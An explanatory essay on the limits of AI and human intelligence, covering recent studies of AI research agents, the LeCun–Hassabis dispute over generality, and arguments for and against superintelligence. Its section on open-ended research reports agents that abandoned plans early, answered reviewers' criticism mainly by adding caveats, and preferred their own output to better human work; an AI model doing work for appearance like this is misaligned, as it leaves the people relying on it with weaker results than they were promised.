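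The October 2026 release that contained the faster Fourier transform tested this on a large scale. OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the model mostly worked from a single prompt. The company published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those tried. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion", as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

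An algorithm can therefore make discoveries that people had credited to insight, whatever insight is. Roli and colleagues argue that a chess program's moves may surprise us but still follow deductively from the rules. They could say the same about the new proofs. But Wiles's proof also follows deductively from axioms, so this can't be what distinguishes his work from a machine's.

Mathematics has an unusually clear test of success, which most paid work lacks. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often human judges rate an AI agent's work on real, paid freelance projects as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of the next best models in its comparison. Anyone who argues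 that such work is beyond algorithms now has to explain why they do two-fifths of it well. However, even the best agent still fails on most of the projects, and the clients set all the goals.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, used a stricter standard that month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

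### Two tests of open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how agents fail. The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional computing credit and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

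On a scale from 1 to 6, the two papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, almost without help. Their initial hypotheses were similar to those of the human researchers, but they went wrong when testing them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

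The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their papers. Both agents stopped with more than half of their credit unspent.

The study is small, and the graders, who had their own answers in mind, knew that an AI had written the papers. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company. The agents had good ideas that nobody had listed for them but abandoned those ideas too soon, which is not quite the failure that Roli and colleagues would predict.

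If so, better organisation might help, and *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) found that it does. The study used a system called Station, in which six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read each other's papers. A supervising agent holds the others to their chosen direction for a minimum period, and all of them must stop regularly to consider whether a human researcher would find their work important. Du and Chung gave the agents the main questions of three published papers, blocked web access, and split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts.

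Station rediscovered 62.7% of the parts on average, compared with 15.4% for an OpenAI system in which one agent delegates to others, and at most 20.6% for another automated research system. Station's scores ranged from 41.9% on a question about memory in neural networks to 75.8% on one about planning in a puzzle-playing program. The planning score fell to 57.9% without the supervisor and the pauses for reflection.

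The models' training data may have included some of the findings, since the planning paper dates from 2025. That would not explain the gap between the systems, because they used the same models. Finding parts of a known answer is also easier than writing a paper that experts would accept. Du and Chung say that the agents remain well behind human researchers, particularly when a finding depends on building a deeper explanation from earlier results. For example, the agents never discovered that the puzzle-playing program plans both forwards from its current position and backwards from its goal.

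### Diminishing returns

Heylighen makes a more modest claim than Roli and colleagues. He accepts that extra computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, programming and proving theorems. But most human decisions concern societies, markets, the weather and other systems whose future is uncertain, where he expects additional reasoning to help less and less. For example, crime statistics can show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system can predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because nobody has the data. He also thinks that AI has already absorbed most of what people have written, so further progress will require new observations of the world.

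Some limit of this kind must exist, since no amount of intelligence helps to predict a fair coin toss. How much a superintelligence could improve on human predictions depends on how close people already are to that limit. If the best possible forecaster would be right about some kind of event 70% of the time and human experts are right 68% of the time, a superintelligence could gain only two percentage points. If the experts are right 55% of the time, it could gain 15. Heylighen gives no estimate of this gap. Prediction is also only one way to deal with uncertainty. A shopkeeper who can't tell when a burglar will come can still buy a better lock, and greater intelligence might help to design one.

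Heylighen cites Kirgis and colleagues as early evidence for his view, but their result doesn't fit it well. People had answered the same two questions better than the agents did, so the necessary information was available, and the agents stopped with plenty of computing power left. Poor judgment held the agents back, and a better model might not have that problem.

His argument that new observations are needed is more convincing, and it agrees with the information bound. AI agents can already collect some observations themselves, as the agents in both research studies did by running experiments on computers. Others are harder to speed up. Finding out what a drug does to people over ten years may take ten years, however fast the researcher thinks.

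## Whether human intelligence is general, universal or specialised

People who argue that algorithms can't handle open-ended problems usually cite humans as minds that can, but scientists disagree about how far human ability extends. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people can understand anything that can be understood. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks human intelligence is specialised and only seems general to those who have it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks the brain is extremely general, though not equally good at everything.

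### Universal explainers

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*. He is partly replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if our brains lack only speed or memory, we can make up the difference with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. If they lacked something that no machine could supply, part of the world would be inexplicable, and he considers that belief no better than an appeal to the supernatural. In his view, a machine could think faster and remember more than we do, but it could not have a kind of understanding that we lack.

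The argument relies on an analogy with universal computers. Circuits built only from parts that compute AND and OR on yes-or-no signals can never compute NOT, because changing an input from "no" to "yes" never changes their output from "yes" to "no". With the addition of a part that computes NOT, circuits can compute every yes-or-no function of any finite number of inputs, so no further part can extend the range. Computers crossed a similar threshold, so any of them can imitate any other if it has enough time and memory. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) applies this to artificial general intelligences, or AGIs. It argues that all thinking is computation, and so "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can equalise.

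*The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) defends the premise that the mind is a universal computer. Turing designed his machine as a model of a person calculating with pencil and paper, and many people now learn programming languages that can express any computation. Rule and Piantadosi think people can not only follow the rules of such systems but also devise and analyse virtually any computation, so no new concept could extend what a human mind can express in principle.

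### Carrying out steps and understanding them

In practice, nobody has unlimited paper or time. If a processor carries out ten billion simple steps a second and a clerk with a pencil carries out one, the clerk would need about 317 years to reproduce one second of a chess program's work. If her successors finished the calculation, they would have an excellent move but would not understand why it was good.

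Some universal Turing machines have fewer than two dozen rules, so a patient child with enough paper could follow them to carry out any computation, including one that derives a result in quantum theory. Doing this wouldn't make the child understand quantum theory, so being universal in Turing's sense is not enough to make someone a universal explainer.

Deutsch distinguishes explaining from computing. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations, whereas a universal computer only has to run the programs it receives. But he treats explaining as something that a mind can do without limit or not at all. Such a threshold has been proved for circuits but only conjectured for explanations. It seems possible for a mind to be able to explain some subjects and not others. Quantum theory has an explanation that no chimpanzee can follow, so another theory could have an explanation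 that no human can follow. Deutsch would have to reply that chimpanzees are below the threshold and humans are above it.

Human history is awkward for this reply because, by Deutsch's own account, people had their full mental potential for a very long time while inventing almost nothing. He blames cultures that trained children to fear anything new. He may be right, but the slow start would also make sense if human ability was more limited and grew as people acquired writing and schools.

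His answer to the limits of memory and lifespan is more convincing. Rule and Piantadosi point out that learning extends memory through *chunking*. Someone who can hold only four items in mind will lose track of the letters I, B, M, F, B, I, C, I, A, U, S, A, unless she knows the four abbreviations they spell. Groups can extend the limits further. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes how people with short lives and fixed brains solve larger problems by accumulating knowledge over generations. If the clerk's calculation could be divided perfectly, a thousand clerks would finish it in under four months.

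They still wouldn't know why the move was good without a shorter account, such as "it traps the bishop". If no shorter account exists, the chess program doesn't have one either, and the machine's advantage is only speed. The hard case for Deutsch would be a short account that a machine could use and no human could grasp.

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that such cases exist. It predicts a barrier for any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has scored that high. This is weak evidence, because IQ scores measure a person's rank among other people. On the usual scale, fewer than one person in 10²³ would reach 250, no matter how easy or hard the concepts were. The paper also sets a high standard, which is whether a human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation. People can understand something without meeting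 that standard, as when they understand why a heated gas expands without following each molecule.

Technology might one day add memory and speed to the brain itself, and a person with these additions might understand things that nobody can today. That would support Deutsch's claim about what people can become, but it wouldn't help anyone who has to deal with a more capable machine before the additions are available.

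### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun had been calling human intelligence specialised for some time. He called the term AGI a misnomer for this reason in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. On a podcast in December 2025, he went further and said that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and that humans only imagine that they are general. His example was chess, at which "we suck" because we lack the speed and memory to explore the possible moves. He also pointed out that robots still can't do what any cat can, although computers mastered calculus decades ago.

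Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree. But he argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and today's large AI models are approximately general in this sense. He found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

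LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, as Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reports. He conceded that the brain is Turing complete in theory, meaning it could carry out any computation given unlimited resources. But he said it is very inefficient at most computations and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

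A rough count shows how small a fraction of possible tasks a human brain could perform. A task with n yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer is one of 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions, because each of the 2ⁿ combinations of inputs can have either answer. Suppose a brain can store 10¹⁶ bits, which gives it at most 2^(10¹⁶) configurations. With just 54 inputs, there are more functions than configurations, since 2⁵⁴ is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶.

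LeCun is therefore right about the fraction, but a machine with a thousand times as much memory would hit the same limit at 64 inputs. This limit applies to every finite solver in almost the same way, so it can't show that humans are especially narrow. Nearly all the missing functions are also patternless lists of answers that nobody would want to learn.

### The case for specialisation

Two months later LeCun and three colleagues published a longer version of the argument, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, walking and abstract reasoning. They reply that the same adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that humans can specialise in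 anything they choose. They reply that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

This example supports their argument less than they want. With 30 legal moves at each turn, looking four moves ahead means considering 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences. At one a second that takes more than nine days, while a program that checks a million a second needs less than a second. Carlsen is slow and has a small working memory, but Deutsch allows for both limits. If Carlsen uses a chess program on his phone, he plays at least as well as the program. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention that some animals navigate by echoes, which humans can't do well, but humans have built sonar.

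Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that humans are neither universal nor general, even by his definitions. Universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter define it, means acting well across all computable environments. General intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, means being able to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. Goldfeder and colleagues call it "far from an obvious fact" that brains are even approximately Turing complete, although LeCun had just conceded that they are in theory. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a small fraction of possible problems, and that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots.

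### Finite energy and infinitely many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that true generality is impossible for any system. A system with finite energy can spend it on a finite set of tasks or spread it over infinitely many. As the number of tasks grows, the energy for each approaches zero, so a specialised system performs better.

A system can divide a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks and still give each one something, if the shares are unequal. Dividing E units equally among n tasks gives each E/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows, but a system could spend half its energy on one task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the third, and so on. Levin's universal search divides its time among infinitely many programs in this way. Tasks far down the list get tiny shares, so the system would be hopeless at most tasks, but it could be very good at the common ones.

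The argument also assumes that each task needs its own energy. Addition is a counterexample, because one method covers infinitely many sums. Most skills fall between these extremes. Suppose someone can learn a trade by watching an expert for 50 hours, or can spend 1,000 hours learning to read and then 5 hours on the manual for each trade. Watching is faster for ten trades (500 hours against 1,050), but reading is faster for a hundred (1,500 hours against 5,000). A finite budget still covers only finitely many trades, but if it is large enough, reading covers more of them than watching.

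Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but they add that it can do harm when tasks compete for the same parts of a network, an effect called *negative transfer*. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks, so finite energy alone doesn't determine whether a specialist outperforms a generalist.

A generalist can also use specialists. The paper's slogan is that one AI should fold our proteins and a different one our laundry, and its main example is AlphaFold, a program built to predict the shapes of proteins. But a laundry-folding robot that needed to know a protein's shape could run AlphaFold. It would have to know that AlphaFold exists, give it the right input and judge whether the output made sense. If no suitable program existed, the robot would have to build one, which might take more resources than it had. Goldfeder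 and colleagues allow for systems of this kind when they write that a combined system would fall short of the specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each query to a dedicated part of the network. With that exception, the slogan is advice about how to organise a system and doesn't limit what the whole system can do.

### Adaptability as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence* in place of AGI. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They expect the best route to be systems that learn from unlabelled data and build models of how the world works in order to plan.

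The energy argument doesn't apply to this goal, because a system that can adapt needs to use energy only on the tasks it meets. It doesn't apply to general intelligence in Hassabis's sense either, because he was also talking about what a system could learn. The new goal is at least as ambitious as most definitions of AGI, several of which require only human-level performance. Goldfeder and colleagues reject those definitions over the name, calling them inconsistent because something limited to human tasks isn't truly general.

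Speed of learning is worth measuring, but it isn't enough to rank systems by adaptability. Suppose one system learns nine of ten tasks in an hour each but can never learn the tenth, while another learns all ten in three hours each. Which is more adaptable depends on how much the tenth task matters. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

### Words and facts

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". Both accept that a brain with unlimited resources could compute anything, that real brains have limits, and that people are better at some things than others. Hassabis calls such a system general, but LeCun doesn't.

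They may still disagree about how much performance a system loses by learning many tasks. Researchers could measure this by training one system on a hundred tasks and a hundred systems on one task each, with the same total computing power, and comparing the results. If the single system fell further behind as the number of tasks grew, that would support Goldfeder and colleagues. If it caught up or moved ahead, the structure shared between tasks would be the more important effect.

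Experiments can also test for blind spots. If a researcher shuffles the pixels of every photograph in a large set, using the same random rearrangement each time, a neural network whose design ignores which pixels are neighbours can learn to recognise cats in the shuffled pictures as well as in the originals. People would probably find this almost impossible, because human vision depends on neighbouring points belonging together. But someone with a computer could work out the original arrangement, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and then recognise the cats by eye. Unaided human vision is therefore specialised, but it is still unknown how many such gaps people can find and close with tools.

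The answer could affect how people try to build AI. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), which also denies that humans are general, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who writes that if human intelligence is one version of a universal method, copying the brain could be the shortest way to that method. If human intelligence is instead a broad collection of abilities that suit human tasks, he writes, AI research is tied to those tasks too.

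Deutsch's claim is harder to test, because someone who fails to understand a theory might succeed with more time or a better teacher. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states a similar conjecture about neural networks, called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people with enough time, good explanations and suitable tools could understand everything a network does. A weaker form says they could understand most of it. Researchers could test the weaker form by giving people an explanation of a network and measuring how well they predict its behaviour on new inputs. If people did steadily worse as networks became more capable, whatever help they had, that would be evidence against Deutsch's claim but would not refute it.

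Deutsch's threshold also led him to predict in 2011 that machines would become explainers in a single jump from something much less powerful. The research agents that rediscovered some parts of published findings and missed others look more like partial explainers. Deutsch could reply that they only imitate explanation, since he thinks getting better at imitating thought brings a machine no closer to thinking.

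In a conversation that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to September 24, 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future GPT-8 had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would show general intelligence. The choice of problem matters to him because human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations", as he is quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* objects that a system could solve quantum gravity without mastering a wide range of other subjects. If Deutsch is right about the threshold, a machine that could really explain one thing could in time explain anything, but if LeCun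 is right, it might only be very good at physics.

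## What the limits imply for superintelligence

A superintelligent machine would only have to outperform people, so it could exist whether human intelligence is universal or narrow. Some writers nevertheless conclude that superintelligence is impossible because all solvers have limits. Most of this argument appears in three essays from 2017: François Chollet's *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, which Hoel later updated for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective.

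### From "no universal solver" to "no superintelligence"

None of the three essays sets out the whole argument, but together they supply these steps:

1. No solver does better than chance across all possible problems.
2. So every intelligence is specialised, and getting better at some problems makes it worse at others.
3. A superintelligence would have to be better than people at everything.
4. Therefore, no superintelligence can exist.

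Chollet took the first step in an essay that cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. An octopus, he wrote, is specialised in being an octopus, and a human in being human. But he didn't take the final step. He expected civilisation as a whole to produce superhuman AI eventually, and denied only that such an AI could rapidly improve itself, a process called an *intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, quotes and answers much of the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

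For the second step, Kelly argues that nobody can optimise every dimension of a machine at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. He calls this the engineer's trade-off.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, because the losses that the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees may fall on problems nobody has. Hoel accepts that the theorem ignores how likely each problem is, so he relies on a broader "No Free Lunch principle" drawn from evolution. He imagines a superorganism fitter than every existing species in every environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade, reproduce faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He writes that such a creature can be defined, but nobody could build it. He thinks the same is true of a single mind that plays perfect Go, tells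 funny stories, bluffs at poker and factors enormous numbers.

The superorganism has to beat every species at its own speciality, but a superintelligence only has to beat one species. A closer parallel would be an animal that outcompetes one other species nearly everywhere that species lives, as grey squirrels have done to red squirrels across most of England.

Trade-offs don't prevent this either. Suppose every mind has a fixed number of points to divide between chess and poetry. A person with 10 points might put 6 into chess and 4 into poetry, while a machine with 100 points puts 50 into each. The machine faces a trade-off, because raising its chess to 60 would lower its poetry to 40, and a second machine with all 100 points in chess would beat it at chess. But the first machine is still far better than the person at both. A reader of Hoel's essay made the similar point that machines can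 be very fast by human standards even though nothing can travel faster than light.

### Minds with many dimensions

Kelly also objects to the phrase "smarter than humans". A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at most other things. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on one scale of intelligence. Kelly concludes that the phrase is meaningless, and that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions but no single AI will exceed them in every dimension.

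*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, replies with an example from baseball. Playing centre field requires running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is better at the job than the post's author because they are better at each of these skills. One person can therefore be better overall than another even if there is no single scale of ability.

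Kelly's intuition works well for minds of similar ability. If two people are equally likely to be ahead in each of ten independent skills, the chance that one of them is ahead in all ten is only 1 in 512. But if a machine has a 99% chance of being ahead of a person in each skill, it has about a 90% chance of being ahead in all ten. With a hundred skills, that chance falls to 37%, although the machine would still be ahead in 99 of them on average.

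Current AI systems are a long way from this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also reject a single scale of intelligence and expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities with subhuman ones. If so, machines will probably overtake people in one skill after another, and nobody will be able to name the day they became more intelligent than people. The CITP post makes the same prediction, but doesn't treat it as a reason to think machines will stop short of overtaking people in every skill.

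### Coin flips and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky agrees with Chollet that no method works in every possible world, but argues that some methods are more general than others in worlds with patterns. As an example, he compares three ways to predict coin flips. The first always gives heads a 73% chance. The second uses *Laplace's rule of succession*, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. This probability starts at 1/2 and rises to 5/6 after four heads in a row. The third also follows Laplace's rule but looks for short repeating patterns, as a person would.

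The table gives each predictor's average log loss per flip in the long run, in bits. Lower numbers are better.

| Predictor | 73% heads | 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeating | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% | 0.84 | 1.79 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Laplace's rule plus patterns | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

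Among the first three predictors, the more general one does at least as well in every column. Generality is a disadvantage when averaged over all possible sequences, where "always 50%" is the best predictor, but the disadvantage is small. Over 1,000 flips, Laplace's rule loses at most 10 bits more than "always 50%" on any sequence.

Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above people on this scale, and people above Laplace's rule. Evolution never prepared people to walk on the Moon, but they can do it because the Moon is similar enough to the Earth that they can apply what they learned here. They would fail in a universe whose future was unrelated to its past, but they don't need to solve problems in such a universe.

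His best-known reply is to ask whether an argument against superhuman AI would also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chollet wrote that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. These points apply to both chimpanzees and humans, so if they ruled out a large gap in ability, they would rule out the one between those two species.

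Chollet had also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that even the smartest people have nearly the same brain as everyone else. If a new mental ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour each gene. The whole species therefore tends to share complex abilities, so differences between people are a poor guide to how much minds in general can differ.

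Chollet claims that civilisation does most of our thinking for us. Yudkowsky replies with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in three days by playing against itself, without any human games, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many generations. This refutes the general claim that no single system can get much further than civilisation has. It is weaker evidence about science, because Go is a bounded problem with exact rules, so a program can generate all the experience it needs, but it can't generate the results of chemistry experiments in the same way. AI's recent successes in mathematics extend Yudkowsky's example to a much richer field, though a machine can check its own work there too.

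The comparison with chimpanzees shows that Chollet's premises would wrongly rule out the large gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans. It doesn't show that an agent could surpass humans by as much.

### Combining specialists

If one network can't do everything well, engineers can build many specialized networks and a program that chooses between them. Suppose each network gets 95% of its own tasks right and the program picks the right network 98% of the time. The combined system gets at least 93% right. If the best people get 80% on each kind of task, the system outperforms them even though none of its parts is general.

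Hoel has two answers. He thinks large integrated systems are hard to build, especially ones with several functions; his doctoral research was partly about when a system breaks down into subsystems. He also expects any generalist to lose to specialists that give up some abilities to improve others. As evidence, he cites a study by Julian Togelius and colleagues in which no game-playing program did well across a range of computer games.

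He later added a note conceding that single AI systems now do well at many tasks without switching between modules. He expects AI to become as general as human intelligence in his lifetime, but still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

His point about competition seems right, but it doesn't support that conclusion. A specialist may beat the combined system at one task while the combined system still beats people at every task. The evolutionary analogy also fits software poorly. An animal has to carry its fur, gills or wings everywhere, whereas a program can load the part it needs and unload it afterwards. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues describe how an AI could train a copy of itself as a specialist, run as many copies as the work requires and then halt them without losing what they learned.

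Kelly could object that a collection isn't one mind. He points out that machines as a class beat people at every physical feat, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything. Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether a system is one agent or a hundred if it pursues goals coherently. Genewein and colleagues likewise count a collective of millions of copies as a single superintelligence. This is reasonable for most purposes, since a firm that loses every contract to a rival has the same problem whether the rival employs one person or ten thousand.

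Combining specialists is harder when a task needs several skills at once. A hundred specialists can form 161,700 groups of three, and nobody could train a separate system to coordinate each group. The coordinator therefore needs some general ability.

### A ceiling on intelligence

Chollet now emphasises a different limit. In posts from March 2026, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, he calls intelligence a "conversion ratio" with an upper bound. On this view, intelligence is roughly how much a mind gets out of the information it has. Raising it is more like making a ball rounder than building a taller tower, because once the ball is nearly round, further work hardly changes it. Chollet accepts that even smart individuals are not quite at the limit, and that machines will be faster and have better memory. But he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external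 tools.

This argument doesn't depend on the no-free-lunch theorem, and it passes Yudkowsky's test. Suppose the best possible learner needs 100 examples to acquire a skill, a human needs 110 and a chimpanzee needs 10,000. The human is then about 90 times as efficient as the chimpanzee, but no machine could learn the skill from even 10% fewer examples than the human.

How close people are to the limit probably varies from task to task. They were not close in Go. Smith suggests that they may be close in choosing a restaurant, and that the mathematician Terence Tao is probably no better at this than other clever people. He also quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, because chance plays too large a part.

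Even with the same conversion ratio, a machine that thought 1,000 times faster would do almost three years of human thinking in a day. External tools only partly make up for a person's slower thinking, because the person still has to read the results and decide what to do next.

Smith gives another reason why a limit on individual intelligence may not matter much. Zeiss, a German company, makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. No one at Zeiss knows the whole method, because it consists of many small tricks spread across its employees. An AI that watched all the employees through cameras and sensors might learn to combine and improve these tricks without being cleverer than the people it watched. Smith also speculates that some phenomena follow regularities too complicated to put into words, and that an AI could use these regularities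 even if no group of people could.

### Better than people, not perfect

Majumdar's dilemma is that solving every problem is either impossible or an empty goal. It matters here only if a superintelligence must be able to solve every problem, as the third step of the argument assumes.

Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of human experts. Programs such as AlphaFold don't count, because they are superhuman in only one field. To fix the comparison, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than this group, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time or less. (The date prevents the experts from first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer.)

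A problem that nobody can solve rules out a universal solver, but it doesn't affect how a machine compares with groups of experts. If neither the machine nor any group of experts can decide whether some program ever halts, the machine is no worse than the experts on that problem.

The word "virtually" is necessary because people are already perfect at some tasks. A careful adult never loses at noughts and crosses, so no machine can do better. If Chollet is right, people may already be near the best possible performance on many tasks, which would limit superintelligence more than any theorem about unsolvable problems. A machine could then outperform people mainly by working faster and doing more things at once.

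Majumdar also rejects comparison with humans, because people differ widely, nobody has agreed on a list of tasks, and results depend on the time and tools available. These problems matter when the two sides are close, but much less when one is far ahead. "The height of a human" is equally vague, yet a full-grown giraffe is taller than any human. Genewein and colleagues also make their comparison less vague by stating how many imaginary experts it involves, how long they have and which tools they can use.

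He also proves that adding enough tasks that a general system can't do to the mix can make it fail his definition, even if the system stays the same. He writes that arbitrarily small changes to the mix are sufficient, but his proof needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If a system may fail 1% of its tasks and currently fails 0.5%, someone would have to replace about half a percent of the mix with tasks it can't do. Changing the mix could also make any group of people fail the definition.

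Majumdar's last result is that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program meets his definition of general intelligence. He infers that an AI can't improve itself by a method that relies on certifying its own generality. It could still test each new version on many tasks and keep the better one, as engineers do now, though it would sometimes make mistakes.

### Which limits remain

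Genewein and colleagues stress that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They list six kinds of limit:

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Speed, energy and density of computation | A signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate precisely enough | A ten-year study of patients |
| Manipulating matter | What anyone can build, and how fast | A power station needs materials and months of construction |
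| Ignorance | Prediction and control | Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly |
| Complexity | Problems that need too many steps | The worst cases of chess on very large boards |
| Logic | What any program can decide or prove | The halting problem |

Some of these limits are far beyond current technology. *Landauer's principle* sets the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit. At that minimum, one watt could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second at room temperature, and existing chips are nowhere near as efficient. Yudkowsky uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of treating every limit as reassuring. He gives the example of a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is still too hot for a fireproof suit to protect someone standing next to it.

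Ignorance limits prediction much sooner. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors keep growing. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring everything 1,000 times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. A better model might remove other errors, but not the error from imprecise measurement.

Genewein and colleagues admit that their list doesn't easily show whether concrete feats such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity are possible. This is hard to determine because there may be many ways to achieve a feat, and proving it impossible means ruling out all of them. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, for example, but we don't know how many bits a computer would have to erase to simulate a brain. Nobody has proved that human cells have to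 age at the rate they do, or that there is a practical way to stop them ageing.

### A proof and a drug

How much a superintelligence could speed up a piece of work depends on what limits the work's pace. If a proof would take a mathematician five years of thought, a machine that thinks just as well but 1,000 times faster would need less than two days, because it doesn't have to wait for anything in the outside world and a computer can check the result.

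Researchers might spend five years finding a compound that could slow ageing, then ten years following patients to see whether it works. A machine that cut the search to two days would shorten the project only from fifteen years to about ten.

Kelly calls the belief that more thinking would remove such delays "thinkism". He argues that a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, and that physicists 1,000 times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help researchers choose what to test, but they run faster than the real process only because they leave something out, and researchers have to find out whether the missing part matters.

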